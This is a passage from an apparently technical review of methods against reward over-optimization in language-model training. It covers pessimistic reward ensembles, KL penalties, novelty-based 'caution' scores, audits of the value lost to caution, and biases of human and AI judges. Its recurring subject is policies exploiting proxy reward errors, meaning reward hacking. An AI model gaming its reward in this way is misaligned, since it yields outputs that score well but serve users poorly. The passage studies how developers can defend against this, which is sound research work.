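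*Preference optimization with an ensemble minimum.* Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, apply the combination to DPO. A policy trained with DPO implies a score for each answer, β · log(π/π_ref). Their method, PEPO, splits the preference data into L parts, trains one policy π_ℓ on each, and takes the lowest of the implied scores. When this minimum goes into the closed form for a KL-regularized policy, the reference policy cancels out:

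π(y|x) ∝ the smallest π_ℓ(y|x), for ℓ = 1, …, L

apart from a correction for each policy's arbitrary offset. Suppose two policies give A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and of 70%, 5% and 25%. The minima are 60%, 5% and 10%, which add up to 75%. Dividing by that total leaves B with 6.7%, although the two policies give it 17.5% on average. To sample from the result, the method draws an answer from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's own probability. Greater disagreement between the policies means more rejected draws.

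Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on coverage of the comparison policy alone and doesn't require knowing which model wrote the answers in the data. But the proof assumes finite lists of prompts and answers, and the bound grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of answers. For language models, both numbers are far too large for the bound to be informative.

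The experiments are more encouraging, and their models, at 7 to 34 billion parameters, are larger than those in the other studies here. As training continued, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose and then fell. With the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, PEPO's win rate rose and leveled off once the ensemble had two or three members. At each method's best point, PEPO won 76.1 ± 1.5% of comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 70.7 ± 1.6% for χ²-regularized DPO. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2 ± 1.2% and 82.8 ± 1.3%. These results come from a less compute-intensive approximation that takes the minimum one token at a time.

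Making the ensemble larger than necessary lowered performance in two of the models. Barla and colleagues attribute this to each policy receiving a smaller share of the data. Taking the minimum over more members is also more pessimistic, which may explain part of the decline. Every method in the comparison includes some regularization toward the reference policy, so the experiments show that adding an ensemble minimum improves on KL alone, but not whether PEPO would do better or worse without KL.

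### Dropping the KL penalty or keeping a little

The argument for dropping the KL penalty is that it penalizes B for being rare, even if all the proxies agree and score B accurately. As the proxies improve, the variance part of the required lead shrinks, but the KL part stays the same until someone lowers β.

The reason to keep some of the KL penalty is that proxies can share errors. Suppose the example contains D instead of C, where D is the answer that all five proxies score near 2.0 although its true reward is 0.2. The variance penalty can't detect D, so only the KL penalty limits how often the policy chooses it. With λ = 1, the expected true reward falls from 0.95 at β = 1 to 0.85 at β = 0.5 and 0.21 at β = 0.1, so weakening the KL penalty is the worst choice here, although it was the best choice with C.

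A small KL weight helps against D only if D is much rarer than B under the reference policy. At β = 0.1, D remains more likely than B unless the reference policy produces D less than about once in 6,300 answers. At β = 0.01, D would have to be about e⁵⁸ times rarer than B. Garbled text can be that improbable because every unlikely word multiplies the improbability, but an overused list format like the one Eisenstein and colleagues observed can't be, because the reference policy writes lists all the time. A small KL penalty therefore protects against a collapse into nonsense with little loss of true performance, but it does very little about ordinary shared biases. A penalty strong enough to suppress those would suppress B too.

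The experiments are compatible with this. Coste and colleagues compared no KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 on pessimistic ensembles, and the small weight prevented a decline. Xu and colleagues compared no penalty with a weight of 0.05 on their pessimistic reward model, and the policy did better without the penalty. The best weight could lie above zero and well below 0.05 in both cases, although the two kinds of reward model may use different scales, and Xu and colleagues tested no weight between zero and 0.05. Their results do give a clear reason not to reuse a KL weight tuned for an ordinary proxy. In the one direct test, reusing such a weight canceled the benefit of the pessimistic reward model and left the policy about four points worse than one trained on the ordinary proxy with the same penalty.

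## Measuring the lost value

A developer can estimate how much true reward a pessimistic rule loses among the answers a model samples, but not how much it loses on good answers the model never samples. At most, the developer can probe the second loss by adding good answers from elsewhere to the pool and checking whether the rule rejects them. Both methods need trusted labels, and most sources of labels favor familiar answers, which makes the loss look smaller than it is.

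### The disagreement audit

If two rules choose the same answer, they earn the same true reward, so only the prompts on which they disagree need labels. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the baseline. The plain mean of the same proxies at the same N isolates the effect of pessimism. Someone deciding whether to adopt pessimism at all should let the mean use the N that suits it best, which may be smaller.
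2. Sample one pool of answers for each prompt and apply both rules to it. Use prompts that played no part in choosing λ.
3. Where the rules agree, record a difference of zero. Where they disagree, obtain trusted scores for the two chosen answers, without telling the labeler which rule chose which.
4. Compute d, the true reward of the cautious choice minus that of the baseline's choice. If d is negative, caution rejected the better answer. If d is positive, caution avoided an overrated one.
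5. Average over all n prompts, including the zeros:

Gross loss = (1/n) · Σ max(0, −d)

Harm avoided = (1/n) · Σ max(0, d)

Net effect = harm avoided − gross loss

Suppose the rules lead to different choices on 240 of 1,000 prompts, and on those prompts the cautious choice is worse by 0.15 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The average effect over all 1,000 prompts is 0.24 × (−0.15) = −0.036. The variance per prompt, including the 760 prompts where the difference is zero, is 0.24 × (1² + 0.15²) − 0.036² = 0.244. The standard error is √(0.244/1,000) = 0.0156, and the 95% interval is −0.036 ± 0.031. Caution probably lowers true performance here, but the loss could be almost twice the estimate or close to zero.

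If the 240 differences follow a normal distribution, the cautious choice is worse on about 134 prompts and better on about 106. The gross loss is then 0.115 per prompt, and the harm avoided is 0.079. A better uncertainty measure could recover up to 0.115 per prompt, about three times the net loss.

Using the same pool for both rules also makes the estimate more precise. If each rule had drawn its own answers, nearly all 1,000 pairs would need labels, and the margin would be ±0.06 with the same standard deviation. A developer who can label only 100 pairs can pick them at random from the 240 disagreements, for a margin of about ±0.047.

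The result is weaker when labels record only which answer is better, because they omit the size of each difference, and here that size is part of the evidence. Pessimistic aggregation has 134 losses and 106 wins, a net loss of 2.8 ± 3.0 percentage points, so the same data no longer rule out zero loss.

Random errors in the labels average out in the net effect, but they inflate both the gross loss and the harm avoided. Suppose the standard deviation of 1 comes from real differences with a standard deviation of 0.8 and label noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. The true gross loss is then 0.096, but the audit's estimate is 0.115. With two independent labels per pair, a developer can use one to decide whether d is negative and the other to measure its size. This gives an estimate of 0.081 on average, because the first label gets the sign of d wrong for some pairs. The true value lies between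 the two estimates, apart from sampling error.

The audit also misses good answers that neither rule chooses, such as B in the earlier example, where the mean picks C and the minimum rule picks A. Adding the answer chosen by a milder penalty as a third candidate would reveal B in that case. Estimating the total shortfall requires labels for the whole pool, which is practical only when a program can check the answers. If the labels are noisy, picking the answer with the highest label would overstate the shortfall.

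Sorting the disagreements by the rejected answer's probability under the reference policy can test whether unfamiliarity causes the loss. A gross loss concentrated among improbable answers suggests that pessimistic aggregation rejects them because they are unusual. An even spread suggests that the proxies disagree for other reasons, such as arbitrary offsets in their scores.

### One pool of answers for every N

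The loss depends on N, and sampling a new pool for each N would be wasteful. *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions using a web browser, gives an estimator that reuses one pool for every N. Coste and colleagues used it for their best-of-N results.

Sample T answers to a prompt, with T at least as large as the largest N of interest. Sort them from the lowest to the highest score under the selection rule, and call them S₁, …, S_T. The estimated true reward of best-of-N is

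V̂(N) = Σᵢ [choose(i − 1, N − 1) / choose(T, N)] · r*(Sᵢ), for i = N, …, T

where choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. The formula averages over every possible subset of N answers from the pool. Answer Sᵢ wins a subset when the other N − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it, and the fraction in brackets is the share of subsets in which this happens. Each subset is itself a random sample of N answers, so the average is unbiased.

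A small example uses A, B and C from before, plus a poor, familiar answer E with proxy scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 and a true reward of 0.5. With T = 4 and N = 2, the top three answers get weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The table gives the estimated true reward under each rule.

| N | Mean | Minimum rule | Variance penalty, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 1.150 | 1.267 |
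| 3 | 0.575 | 1.175 | 1.525 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 1.700 |

The mean gets worse as N grows because larger subsets are more likely to contain C. The minimum rule does slightly worse at N = 4 than at N = 3 because A is always available at N = 4 and the rule always prefers it to B. An audit at N = 4 alone would show the minimum rule's gain of 0.8 over the mean but not this decline.

The highest-scoring answer has a weight of N/T. When N equals T, the estimate for each prompt depends on a single answer, so T should be several times the largest N if possible. Large pools take a lot of compute, though. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

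Human labels would cost far more, but a developer can label only the top-ranked answers, which carry most of the weight. With T = 1,000 and N = 100, the top 44 answers carry about 99% of it. A developer can also label just a few answers drawn at random in proportion to their weights, which keeps the estimate unbiased but makes it noisier.

The difference between two rules' curves is the net effect at each N. Measuring the gross loss requires drawing random subsets and running the audit on each, because the loss depends on which answers the rules choose from the same subset. Since subsets from one pool overlap, the margin of error should be calculated from the variation between prompts. The formula assumes that an answer's score doesn't depend on the other candidates. A rule that centers each proxy's scores on the average of the candidates breaks this assumption unless the centering always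 uses the whole pool.

### Labels from gold reward models and answer checkers

A bias in the labels matters only if it affects the two chosen answers differently. In the audit example, labels that favor the cautious choice by an average of 0.15 would erase the measured loss. Familiarity bias favors the cautious choice because that choice is usually the more familiar one. Labels can also overrate the same answers that the proxies overrate. They then score the mean's choices too high, which makes the measured loss from caution larger than the true loss.

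Gold reward models can be biased toward longer answers and answers with lists. Coste and colleagues took their gold model from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that simulates human feedback, and trained the proxies on the gold model's labels. If the gold model overrates some kind of answer, the experiment treats those answers as truly good, and a rule that avoids them appears to lose value. *AlpacaFarm* found both preferences in its simulated annotators and its human ones.

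Eisenstein and colleagues trained their larger evaluator on the same human preferences as the proxies, so its errors might be correlated with the proxies' errors. They therefore added a second judge, a general language model that had not seen the preference data. Their results also suggest that an evaluator should differ from the proxies in its pretraining. When one reward model selected the best of several answers, others with the same pretraining seed rated its choices much higher than models with different seeds did. Reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

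*WebGPT* scored its selected answers with a validation reward model trained on a separate part of the data. The model's predictions matched human preferences well up to N = 64, but the paper expected them to become too high at large N, because selection would eventually exploit the validation model's errors too.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found signs of familiarity bias, the overvaluing of frequent words, in ten open reward models. They asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and scored every entry in each model's vocabulary (about 128,000 to 256,000 words and word fragments) as the answer. The bias may be weaker in full-length answers, where much more than word frequency can affect the score. Similarly trained models also differed a great deal, so replacing one gold model with another could change the measured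 loss.

Programs that check math answers or run tests on code avoid most of this. They usually err by rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected form, and a language model that compares answers with a reference can make the same mistake. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared such a model with human raters on questions about statutes. The raters judged 72% of the answers correct, and the model rejected 15% of those. It accepted only about 3% of the answers that the raters judged incorrect. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the official ones.

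Suppose a checker marks 15% of correct unusual answers wrong but makes no such mistakes on familiar ones. An audit using that checker finds only 85% of the cases in which pessimistic aggregation passed over a correct unusual answer for a wrong familiar one. The audit also credits pessimistic aggregation with a false gain whenever both answers are correct and the checker marks the passed-over unusual one wrong, so people should review a sample of the passed-over answers that the checker marked wrong. Pass-or-fail labels also hide differences between two correct solutions, so a loss measured on math problems is weak evidence of the loss in open-ended writing.

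### Human raters

For many products, human ratings are the closest available measure of the true reward. But Zhang and colleagues found that raters also favor typical text when answers are equally correct, so an audit with human labels can miss some of the lost value.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* has evidence from a setting where novelty matters more. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) worked with a medical school on a real grant competition. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 research proposals to each of 142 researchers, who didn't know who had written them. Scores rose with novelty at low levels of novelty, but highly novel proposals got lower scores. Nobody knows the true value of the proposals, and Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that highly novel research is worse on average.

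In the same experiment, evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field. Differences in how far a proposal was from the evaluator's field accounted for 1.1 points on a 10-point scale. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts notice more flaws, and they found signs that expert rankings were more meaningful than averages over larger, less expert groups, especially among the best proposals. With only 240 disagreements to label, a developer may be able to afford a few experts instead of a larger panel.

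Human raters can also overrate the answers that pessimistic aggregation is meant to reject. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposes that assertive or complex language makes people more likely to believe a statement. If so, raters score confident wrong answers too high, and rejecting those answers looks like a loss in true performance. Checking factual claims before scoring an answer should reduce this error.

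Open-ended prompts add a lot of noise to preference labels. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers, and on some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly over the options, so a single label would be nearly random. The net effect can still be measured with enough pairs, but the gross loss needs the correction with independent labels.

### AI judges

Language models are the cheapest judges of open-ended answers, but they may favor text that is easy for them to predict. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) tested this with conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. The researchers grouped the pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. Most of the judges preferred the answer with lower perplexity more strongly than people did,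 whether or not the judge had written it.

If the two chosen answers differ in perplexity, this bias favors the more predictable one. But the models in that study are old, and newer evidence is mixed. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity, so the difference explains roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed the stylistic cues that distinguish models. If familiarity were the cause, judges should still have favored their own selections, but they showed no significant preference after controls for quality and for how strict each judge was.

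Nik Khah and Bahreini found that training barely changed judges' taste for predictable stories, but a judge may have a preference before training. One of their two untrained base models favored the more predictable story by about 2.3 percentage points on an average pair, while the other had no clear preference. Training did make the judges more sensitive to story length and to the order of the two stories. It is therefore worth controlling for length in an audit, and the judge should see each pair in both orders.

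Their test of basic competence in a judge would also suit an audit. They paired stories with copies whose words were in random order and accepted a judge only if it preferred the intact story in at least 80% of pairs. All the judges passed when asked which story was "better", but the trained ones failed when asked which was "more creative". A developer who wants to know whether pessimistic aggregation rejects creative answers therefore shouldn't ask an AI judge which answer is "more creative".

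Judges may also favor their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models judge whether answers met criteria that a program could verify. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to mark the criterion as met if they had written the answer. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias without removing it. In a disagreement audit, a judge's general preference for its own work largely cancels out because both answers come from the same policy, but not when the pool contains answers by people or other models.

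The safest way to use an AI judge is to measure its bias on the audit's own disagreements. If the judge labels all 240 pairs and people label a random 60 of them, the corrected estimate is the judge's average d over the 240 plus the average of the human value minus the AI value on the 60. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, the margin on the net effect is about ±0.044, compared with ±0.061 for the 60 human labels alone and ±0.031 for 240 human labels. The correction removes the judge's bias relative to the human raters, but not any bias the raters have themselves.

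### Good answers that the model never samples

A solution that the model produces once in 10,000 answers has a 5% chance of appearing in a pool of 512. A developer would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding it. If the solution is missing, both rules choose from the same inferior answers, and the audit shows no loss from rejecting it. That is correct for best-of-N at this pool size, because no choice of λ could have selected the solution. In reinforcement learning, however, a reward that scored the solution highly could gradually have made it common.

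A developer can test for this loss by adding good solutions from outside to the pool. Suppose experts write an unusual but excellent solution for each of 100 prompts. The cautious rule rejects 70 of them and the mean rejects 40, with 35 rejected by both. The cautious rule's rejection rate is then 30 percentage points higher, with a margin of about ±11. If each extra rejection lowers true reward by 0.5 on average, the loss is 0.15 per prompt for which such a solution is available. The experiment can't show how often such solutions are available in actual use, so it can't estimate the loss there.

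An expert's text may also seem unfamiliar because a person wrote it, even if its approach is common. Evaluators can separate these effects by rewriting the solutions in the model's usual style and checking that their substance hasn't changed. They can then add ordinary expert solutions and bad unusual ones, written in the same style. If the rule accepts the ordinary solutions but rejects the unusual ones equally often whether they are excellent or bad, it is responding to unfamiliarity rather than quality.

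Solutions from other language models are cheaper but may not be independent. *Artificial Hivemind* reports average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers to the same open-ended prompts, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with clearly different ideas exceeded the original study's threshold of 0.8, though the original study's pairs did so two to three times as often.

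Models still repeat each other's ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. The researchers also found many rarer comparisons, so a developer should count the distinct ideas in the pool rather than the models that contributed to it.

Changing the prompt can bring out some of the rarer ideas. Zhang and colleagues asked a model for five answers and their probabilities, which increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one answer at a time. A developer can add these answers to the pool before turning to outside experts, but this only adds solutions the model can already produce.

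People, rather than AI models, should judge the inserted solutions. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), human experts preferred research questions based on what scientists had asked, while AI judges preferred the best of five questions from GPT-5.5. The experts often found GPT-5.5's questions narrow, like small changes to the background papers. A probe using those AI judges would have counted rejecting the scientists' questions as a benefit of caution.

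### Effects of training and unreported settings

An audit of sampled answers cannot predict all the effects of using the cautious score as a training reward, because the policy changes with each update and eventually writes answers that the original pool did not contain. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models' scores for a policy's answers diverged more as training went on, especially under a weak KL penalty. A λ that rejects few good answers at the start may therefore reject many more later.

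To measure the loss after training, a developer must train at least two policies, one on the mean and one on the cautious score, with several random seeds each. Variation between runs limits the precision, however many prompts the developer labels. With three runs per rule and a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, the margin on the difference is ±0.11, about three times the loss of 0.036 in the audit example. Repeating the audit on answers from several stages of training takes less work and can show when the rejections begin. But it only compares choices among one policy's answers, so it doesn't show what the other policy would have learned to write.

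A comparison that uses only the best penalty weight λ, like the main ones by Coste and colleagues, has a measured regret of zero by construction, so it can understate the loss in true performance. Someone who picks λ without access to the gold score can do much worse, although the exact value mattered little in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

Picking the penalty weight with the best measured result also overstates how well that weight performs. If six weights are equally good and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.015, the highest measurement will be about 0.019 too high on average, which is more than half the net loss in the audit example. Choosing the weight on one set of prompts and auditing it on another removes this error. Publishing the results for every weight tested lets readers calculate the regret.

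## Choosing how pessimistic to be

A developer can choose the degree of pessimism in five steps:

1. Put all the proxies' scores on one scale.
2. Check on held-out labels that the uncertainty measure predicts actual errors.
3. Try a range of λ values at the N or KL distance that the system will use.
4. Choose the value with the best net effect, counting severe failures more heavily if they matter more.
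5. Repeat the procedure when the policy or the proxies change.

The order matters because a sweep over λ always returns a best value, even if the scores are badly scaled or the uncertainty measure is useless.

### Putting the proxies on one scale

A good way to put the proxies on a common scale is to subtract each one's average score over the prompt's candidates, then divide by its typical spread, calculated once across many prompts. The subtraction removes the arbitrary constants that distort the minimum rule and the variance penalty. One overall calibration per proxy isn't enough because, as Afrin and Shihab point out, it can leave offsets that differ from prompt to prompt. Dividing by each prompt's own spread would magnify trivial differences into apparent disagreement on prompts where all the answers are about equally good.

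If a developer skips this step, one proxy can dominate the result. Counting how often each proxy gives the lowest score reveals the problem. Five interchangeable proxies should each give the lowest score for about 20% of candidates. If one of them does so for 60%, the minimum rule mostly returns that proxy's score.

The uncertainty measure also needs a scale. Yu and colleagues standardize both the reward and the uncertainty, so at λ = 1 the penalty for one standard deviation of uncertainty equals one standard deviation of reward. This makes λ easier to compare between tasks.

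The effect of some penalties also depends on where zero is on the reward scale. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) divides a score by an amount that grows with its uncertainty, instead of subtracting a penalty. Halving a score of −1 gives −0.5, so uncertainty would raise a bad answer's score. Centering makes many scores negative, so this kind of discount needs a meaningful zero point first.

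### Testing the uncertainty measure

The second step is to sort labeled pairs of answers by uncertainty, divide them into five equal groups, and count how often the proxies prefer the wrong answer in each. This needs labels that the proxies were not trained on. If the error rate rises from 10% in the most certain group to 40% in the least certain, the uncertainty measure is informative. If the error rate stays near 25% in all five groups, a penalty based on the measure will mostly reject answers at random.

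*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) reports a related check with five preference models and 37,614 pairs of answers. The variance of the five predicted probabilities averaged 0.0100 on pairs where the ensemble disagreed with a synthetic oracle and 0.0057 where it agreed. These correspond to standard deviations of about 10 and 7.5 percentage points. Variance therefore tracks error, but the two groups probably overlap a great deal. Only 9% of pairs had a variance above 0.02.

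The check should include answers like those that optimization will select, because a proxy can be less accurate on these than on ordinary pairs. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired answers that a policy wrote during reinforcement learning with the starting model's answers to the same prompts. They separated the answers in which every token (a word or word fragment) was plausible given the proxy's training data from those with at least one implausible token. Over three runs, the proxy ranked 72% to 76% of the pairs correctly in the plausible group, about as well as on its ordinary test set, but only 58% to 62% in the other group. The share of answers with implausible tokens grew during training.

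A penalty helps if the proxies overrate uncertain answers on average, but not if they underrate them. Comparing standardized proxy scores with labels for the top-ranked answers shows which they do.

The error rate in the most certain group is worth checking separately, because it reflects errors that the proxies share, and these don't show up as disagreement. If this rate is high, raising λ won't help much.

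An uncertainty measure can also fail by repeating the score. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), a reward model predicts both a score and a variance, but the two stayed strongly correlated until the researchers added coarse anchor labels. Suppose that u rises in a straight line with the score, so that u = g + h · r̂ with h above zero. Then

r̂ − λu = (1 − λh) · r̂ − λg

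The ranking of answers stays the same until λ passes 1/h, and then it reverses completely. A sweep over λ would show no effect and then a sudden collapse.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) builds calibration into the reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer. Conformal calibration adjusts such ranges on held-out data until they contain the intended share of labels. This guarantee normally assumes that new answers resemble the calibration data, but they resemble it less as the policy changes. For developers choosing between designs, *RewardUQ* (2026) evaluates existing uncertainty-aware reward models and analyzes how architecture and training settings affect their uncertainty estimates.

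### The caution method and its sweep

Yu and colleagues call their penalty caution because it reverses curiosity, a technique that rewards a learning system for reaching situations it predicts badly. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the reward model and take the output of its first 10 layers as the features of an answer.
2. Sample answers from the language model to a set of training problems. This step needs no quality labels.
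3. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the features of those answers by minimizing the squared error.
4. For a new answer, use the predictor's squared error as the uncertainty u. It tends to be larger for answers unlike those in training.
5. Standardize r̂ and u, combine them, and return the candidate with the highest result.

The experiments used the OASST reward model and a predictor trained on at most 5,000 examples from GSM8K. In the GSM8K sweep shown earlier, accuracy at N = 512 was 1.2 points lower with the novelty score alone than with the best mixing weight, 0.8, and 9.8 points lower with no pessimism.

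The 1.2-point difference could be due to chance. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, and if 5% of them change between right and wrong when the weight goes from 0.8 to 1, the margin of error is about ±1.2 points. The 9.8-point loss is far too large to be due to chance.

A mixing weight w corresponds to λ = w/(1 − w) in the form r̂ − λu, so the six weights in the sweep (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1) correspond to λ values of 0, 0.25, 0.67, 1.5, 4 and infinity. A developer who stopped at λ = 1, assuming it was already strict, would have missed the best value. The paper's appendix gives the weight as 0.2 in the text but 0.8 in the table of settings. Only 0.8 fits the main result of 81.1%, and anyone who copied 0.2 would get little protection.

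When sweeping λ, the strength of optimization matters as much as the range of values tested. With each weight at its best N, λ = 0.2 reaches 79.5% accuracy, 2.6 points below λ = 0.8. At N = 512, it is 8.5 points behind. A sweep at a small N can therefore make a weak penalty look adequate. If that penalty were then used at a larger N in deployment, the proxy score would rise while labeled quality fell.

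The same problem is worse in reinforcement learning, which can move a policy much further from the reference than best-of-N does. A best-of-N sweep on the starting model's answers therefore isn't a reliable way to choose λ. It is safer to sweep on answers from a policy already trained to the intended distance and confirm the choice with a few full training runs.

The sweep needs fewer than one label per setting, because different values of λ often select the same answer. In a fixed pool, raising λ can only move the choice to answers with lower uncertainty and lower proxy scores. With answers A, B and C from the earlier example, three labels give the true reward at every λ. If r̂ and u vary independently and normally over 512 candidates, the rule selects only about four different answers as λ goes from zero to infinity, and labeling those gives the true reward at every λ, including values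 between the tested ones.

The predictor also needs tuning, and its training error is a bad guide to how well it will work. Predictors with the same architecture as the reward model had a lower training error than simplified ones (0.127 compared with 0.242 to 0.281) but gave lower accuracy at the largest N (78.4% to 80.2% compared with 81.3% to 82.2%). Yu and colleagues explain that a predictor can become so good that it also reproduces the features of unfamiliar answers, which makes those answers look familiar.

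### Why a poor proxy favors more pessimism

Yu and colleagues applied the predictor they had trained on GSM8K to two harder tasks, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. The table gives accuracy at N = 512, with the highest accuracy at any N in parentheses.

| Task | Reward model alone | Both combined | Novelty score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) | 80.3% (81.3%) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% (11.5%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) |
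| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% (17.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

On the two harder tasks, the novelty score alone beat the combination. A small calculation shows why. Standardize everything, and let a be the correlation between the proxy score and the true reward, b the correlation between familiarity (−u) and the true reward, and c the correlation between the proxy score and familiarity. If the relationships are linear and the variables normal, the best weight is

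λ = (b − ac) / (a − bc)

When c is zero, the best λ is b/a. With a = b = 0.4, that is 1. If a worse proxy lowers a to 0.1, the best λ rises to 4. With a = 0.1, b = 0.4 and c = 0.25, the denominator in the general formula is zero, so the proxy adds nothing beyond familiarity and the best rule ignores it. On BigBench-Hard, selecting more strongly by the reward model made the answers worse, so a was probably negative among the top-ranked answers.

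Familiarity was informative on GSM8K partly because it reflects whether an answer is formatted correctly. Yu and colleagues explain that most answers to easy problems contain the correct result, but some aren't in the required format, and the novelty score filters these out. In one example, it moved a short, correct, well-formatted answer from 976th place to first out of 1,000. A simple program could also check the format. The paper doesn't compare caution with a reward model plus such a program, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires a novelty score.

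### When the best answers are unusual

On tasks whose best answers are unusual, b can be zero or negative. With a = 0.4, b = −0.1 and c = 0, the best λ is −0.25, so the rule should slightly reward novelty. Any positive λ would then lower the expected true reward.

The theory behind caution excludes this case. Yu and colleagues represent answers as vectors of features and assume that the true reward depends only on features found in the predictor's training data. The proxy agrees with the true reward on these features but may also respond to others. Unfamiliar features therefore add no value, so suppressing them can only help. Under further simplifying conditions, caution's shortfall against the best of N candidates becomes a negligible fraction of the achievable reward as N grows. Plain best-of-N always loses a fixed fraction, which is 29% if the unfamiliar features contribute as much variation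 to the proxy score as the familiar ones.

The three benchmarks don't test this assumption, because their questions have definite correct answers. Yu and colleagues expect caution to carry over to safety and alignment tasks, but they didn't test that either. For open-ended writing or research, a developer should first estimate b by removing badly formatted answers, taking the candidates with the highest proxy scores, and correlating their novelty with trusted labels. If familiar answers aren't better, a novelty penalty is unsuitable, even if ensemble disagreement still predicts errors.

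### Choosing by net effect

The sweep should end with a comparison of true reward across values of λ, as estimated in the disagreement audit. Choosing the λ at which quality declines least as N grows would favor pessimism whether or not it improves true reward. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 1.0 point between the best N and N = 512 with the novelty score alone and by 1.5 points with the combination, but the combination was more accurate both at its best N and at N = 512.

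Average true reward can hide rare disasters, so a developer may want to charge extra for them. Suppose a sweep gives these results, and each severe failure costs an additional 5 points of true reward:

| λ | Average true reward | Severe failures per 1,000 prompts | Average after the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 12 | 0.640 |
| 1 | 0.710 | 8 | 0.670 |
| 2 | 0.695 | 3 | 0.680 |
| 4 | 0.650 | 2 | 0.640 |

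The plain average is highest at λ = 1, and the adjusted average is highest at λ = 2. Moving from λ = 1 to λ = 2 lowers the plain average by 0.015 points per prompt and prevents five severe failures per 1,000 prompts, so λ = 2 is the better choice if a severe failure counts as a loss of more than 3 points. Stating this threshold makes the decision easier to review than calling a setting "conservative".

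The difference between eight and three failures could easily be chance, however. Measuring rare failures requires many more prompts, or prompts chosen to provoke them. A developer who uses provoking prompts must also estimate how common such prompts are in actual use, or the sweep will overstate how much pessimism is needed.

### When to repeat the sweep

A λ chosen for the old policy's answers may not suit a new policy, which writes different ones. This affects caution directly, because its predictor was trained on the old policy's answers. If training produces a better but different style, the novelty score will count against every answer in that style. A warning sign is that the average uncertainty of new answers rises while their labeled quality holds steady or improves.

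Better proxies usually need less pessimism. In the correlation example with b = 0.4 and c = 0, improving the proxy from a = 0.1 to a = 0.4 lowers the best λ from 4 to 1. The gain from best-of-N is proportional to the correlation between the combined score and the true reward, which would rise from 0.41 to 0.57 if λ were lowered to 1 but only to 0.49 if λ stayed at 4. Keeping λ at 4 would therefore lose about half of the improvement, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the new proxy was hardly better.

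With the minimum rule, adding proxies changes the degree of pessimism even if nothing else changes, so it also calls for a new comparison.

### Setting λ by confidence level or theory

A confidence level seems to avoid the need for a sweep. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* scores each answer by

r̂(x, y) − q · √(φᵀSφ / n)

where φ is a list of 2,048 features of the prompt and answer, S is a matrix estimated from the data, and n is the number of comparisons. The square root is the standard error of the predicted reward, and q plays the role of λ. The usual 95% interval has q = 1.96. The method also estimates how reliable different annotators are and allows for this in the standard error.

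With high probability, the average shortfall from the truly best of the same candidates is at most 3q/√n times a factor that measures how poorly the data cover the best answers. Quadrupling the number of comparisons, n, halves the bound. The proof assumes that the true reward is a linear function of the known features, that the data vary enough to estimate every parameter, and that the fitting procedure starts close to the correct values. The standard error accounts only for error from limited data. If the features omit something important, the resulting error remains as n grows, even though the penalty shrinks toward zero.

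The guarantee also holds only if q is large enough to cover the error in all the reward parameters at once. With 2,048 parameters and approximately normal errors, q must be about 46, more than 20 times the usual 1.96. Covering only 128 candidates for one prompt takes a q of about 3.5. A separate "95% lower bound" on each answer is therefore much less cautious than it sounds when a rule picks the highest of many bounds.

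In the experiment, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model judged the selected answers to 805 prompts:

| N | Plain best-of-N | Pessimistic best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

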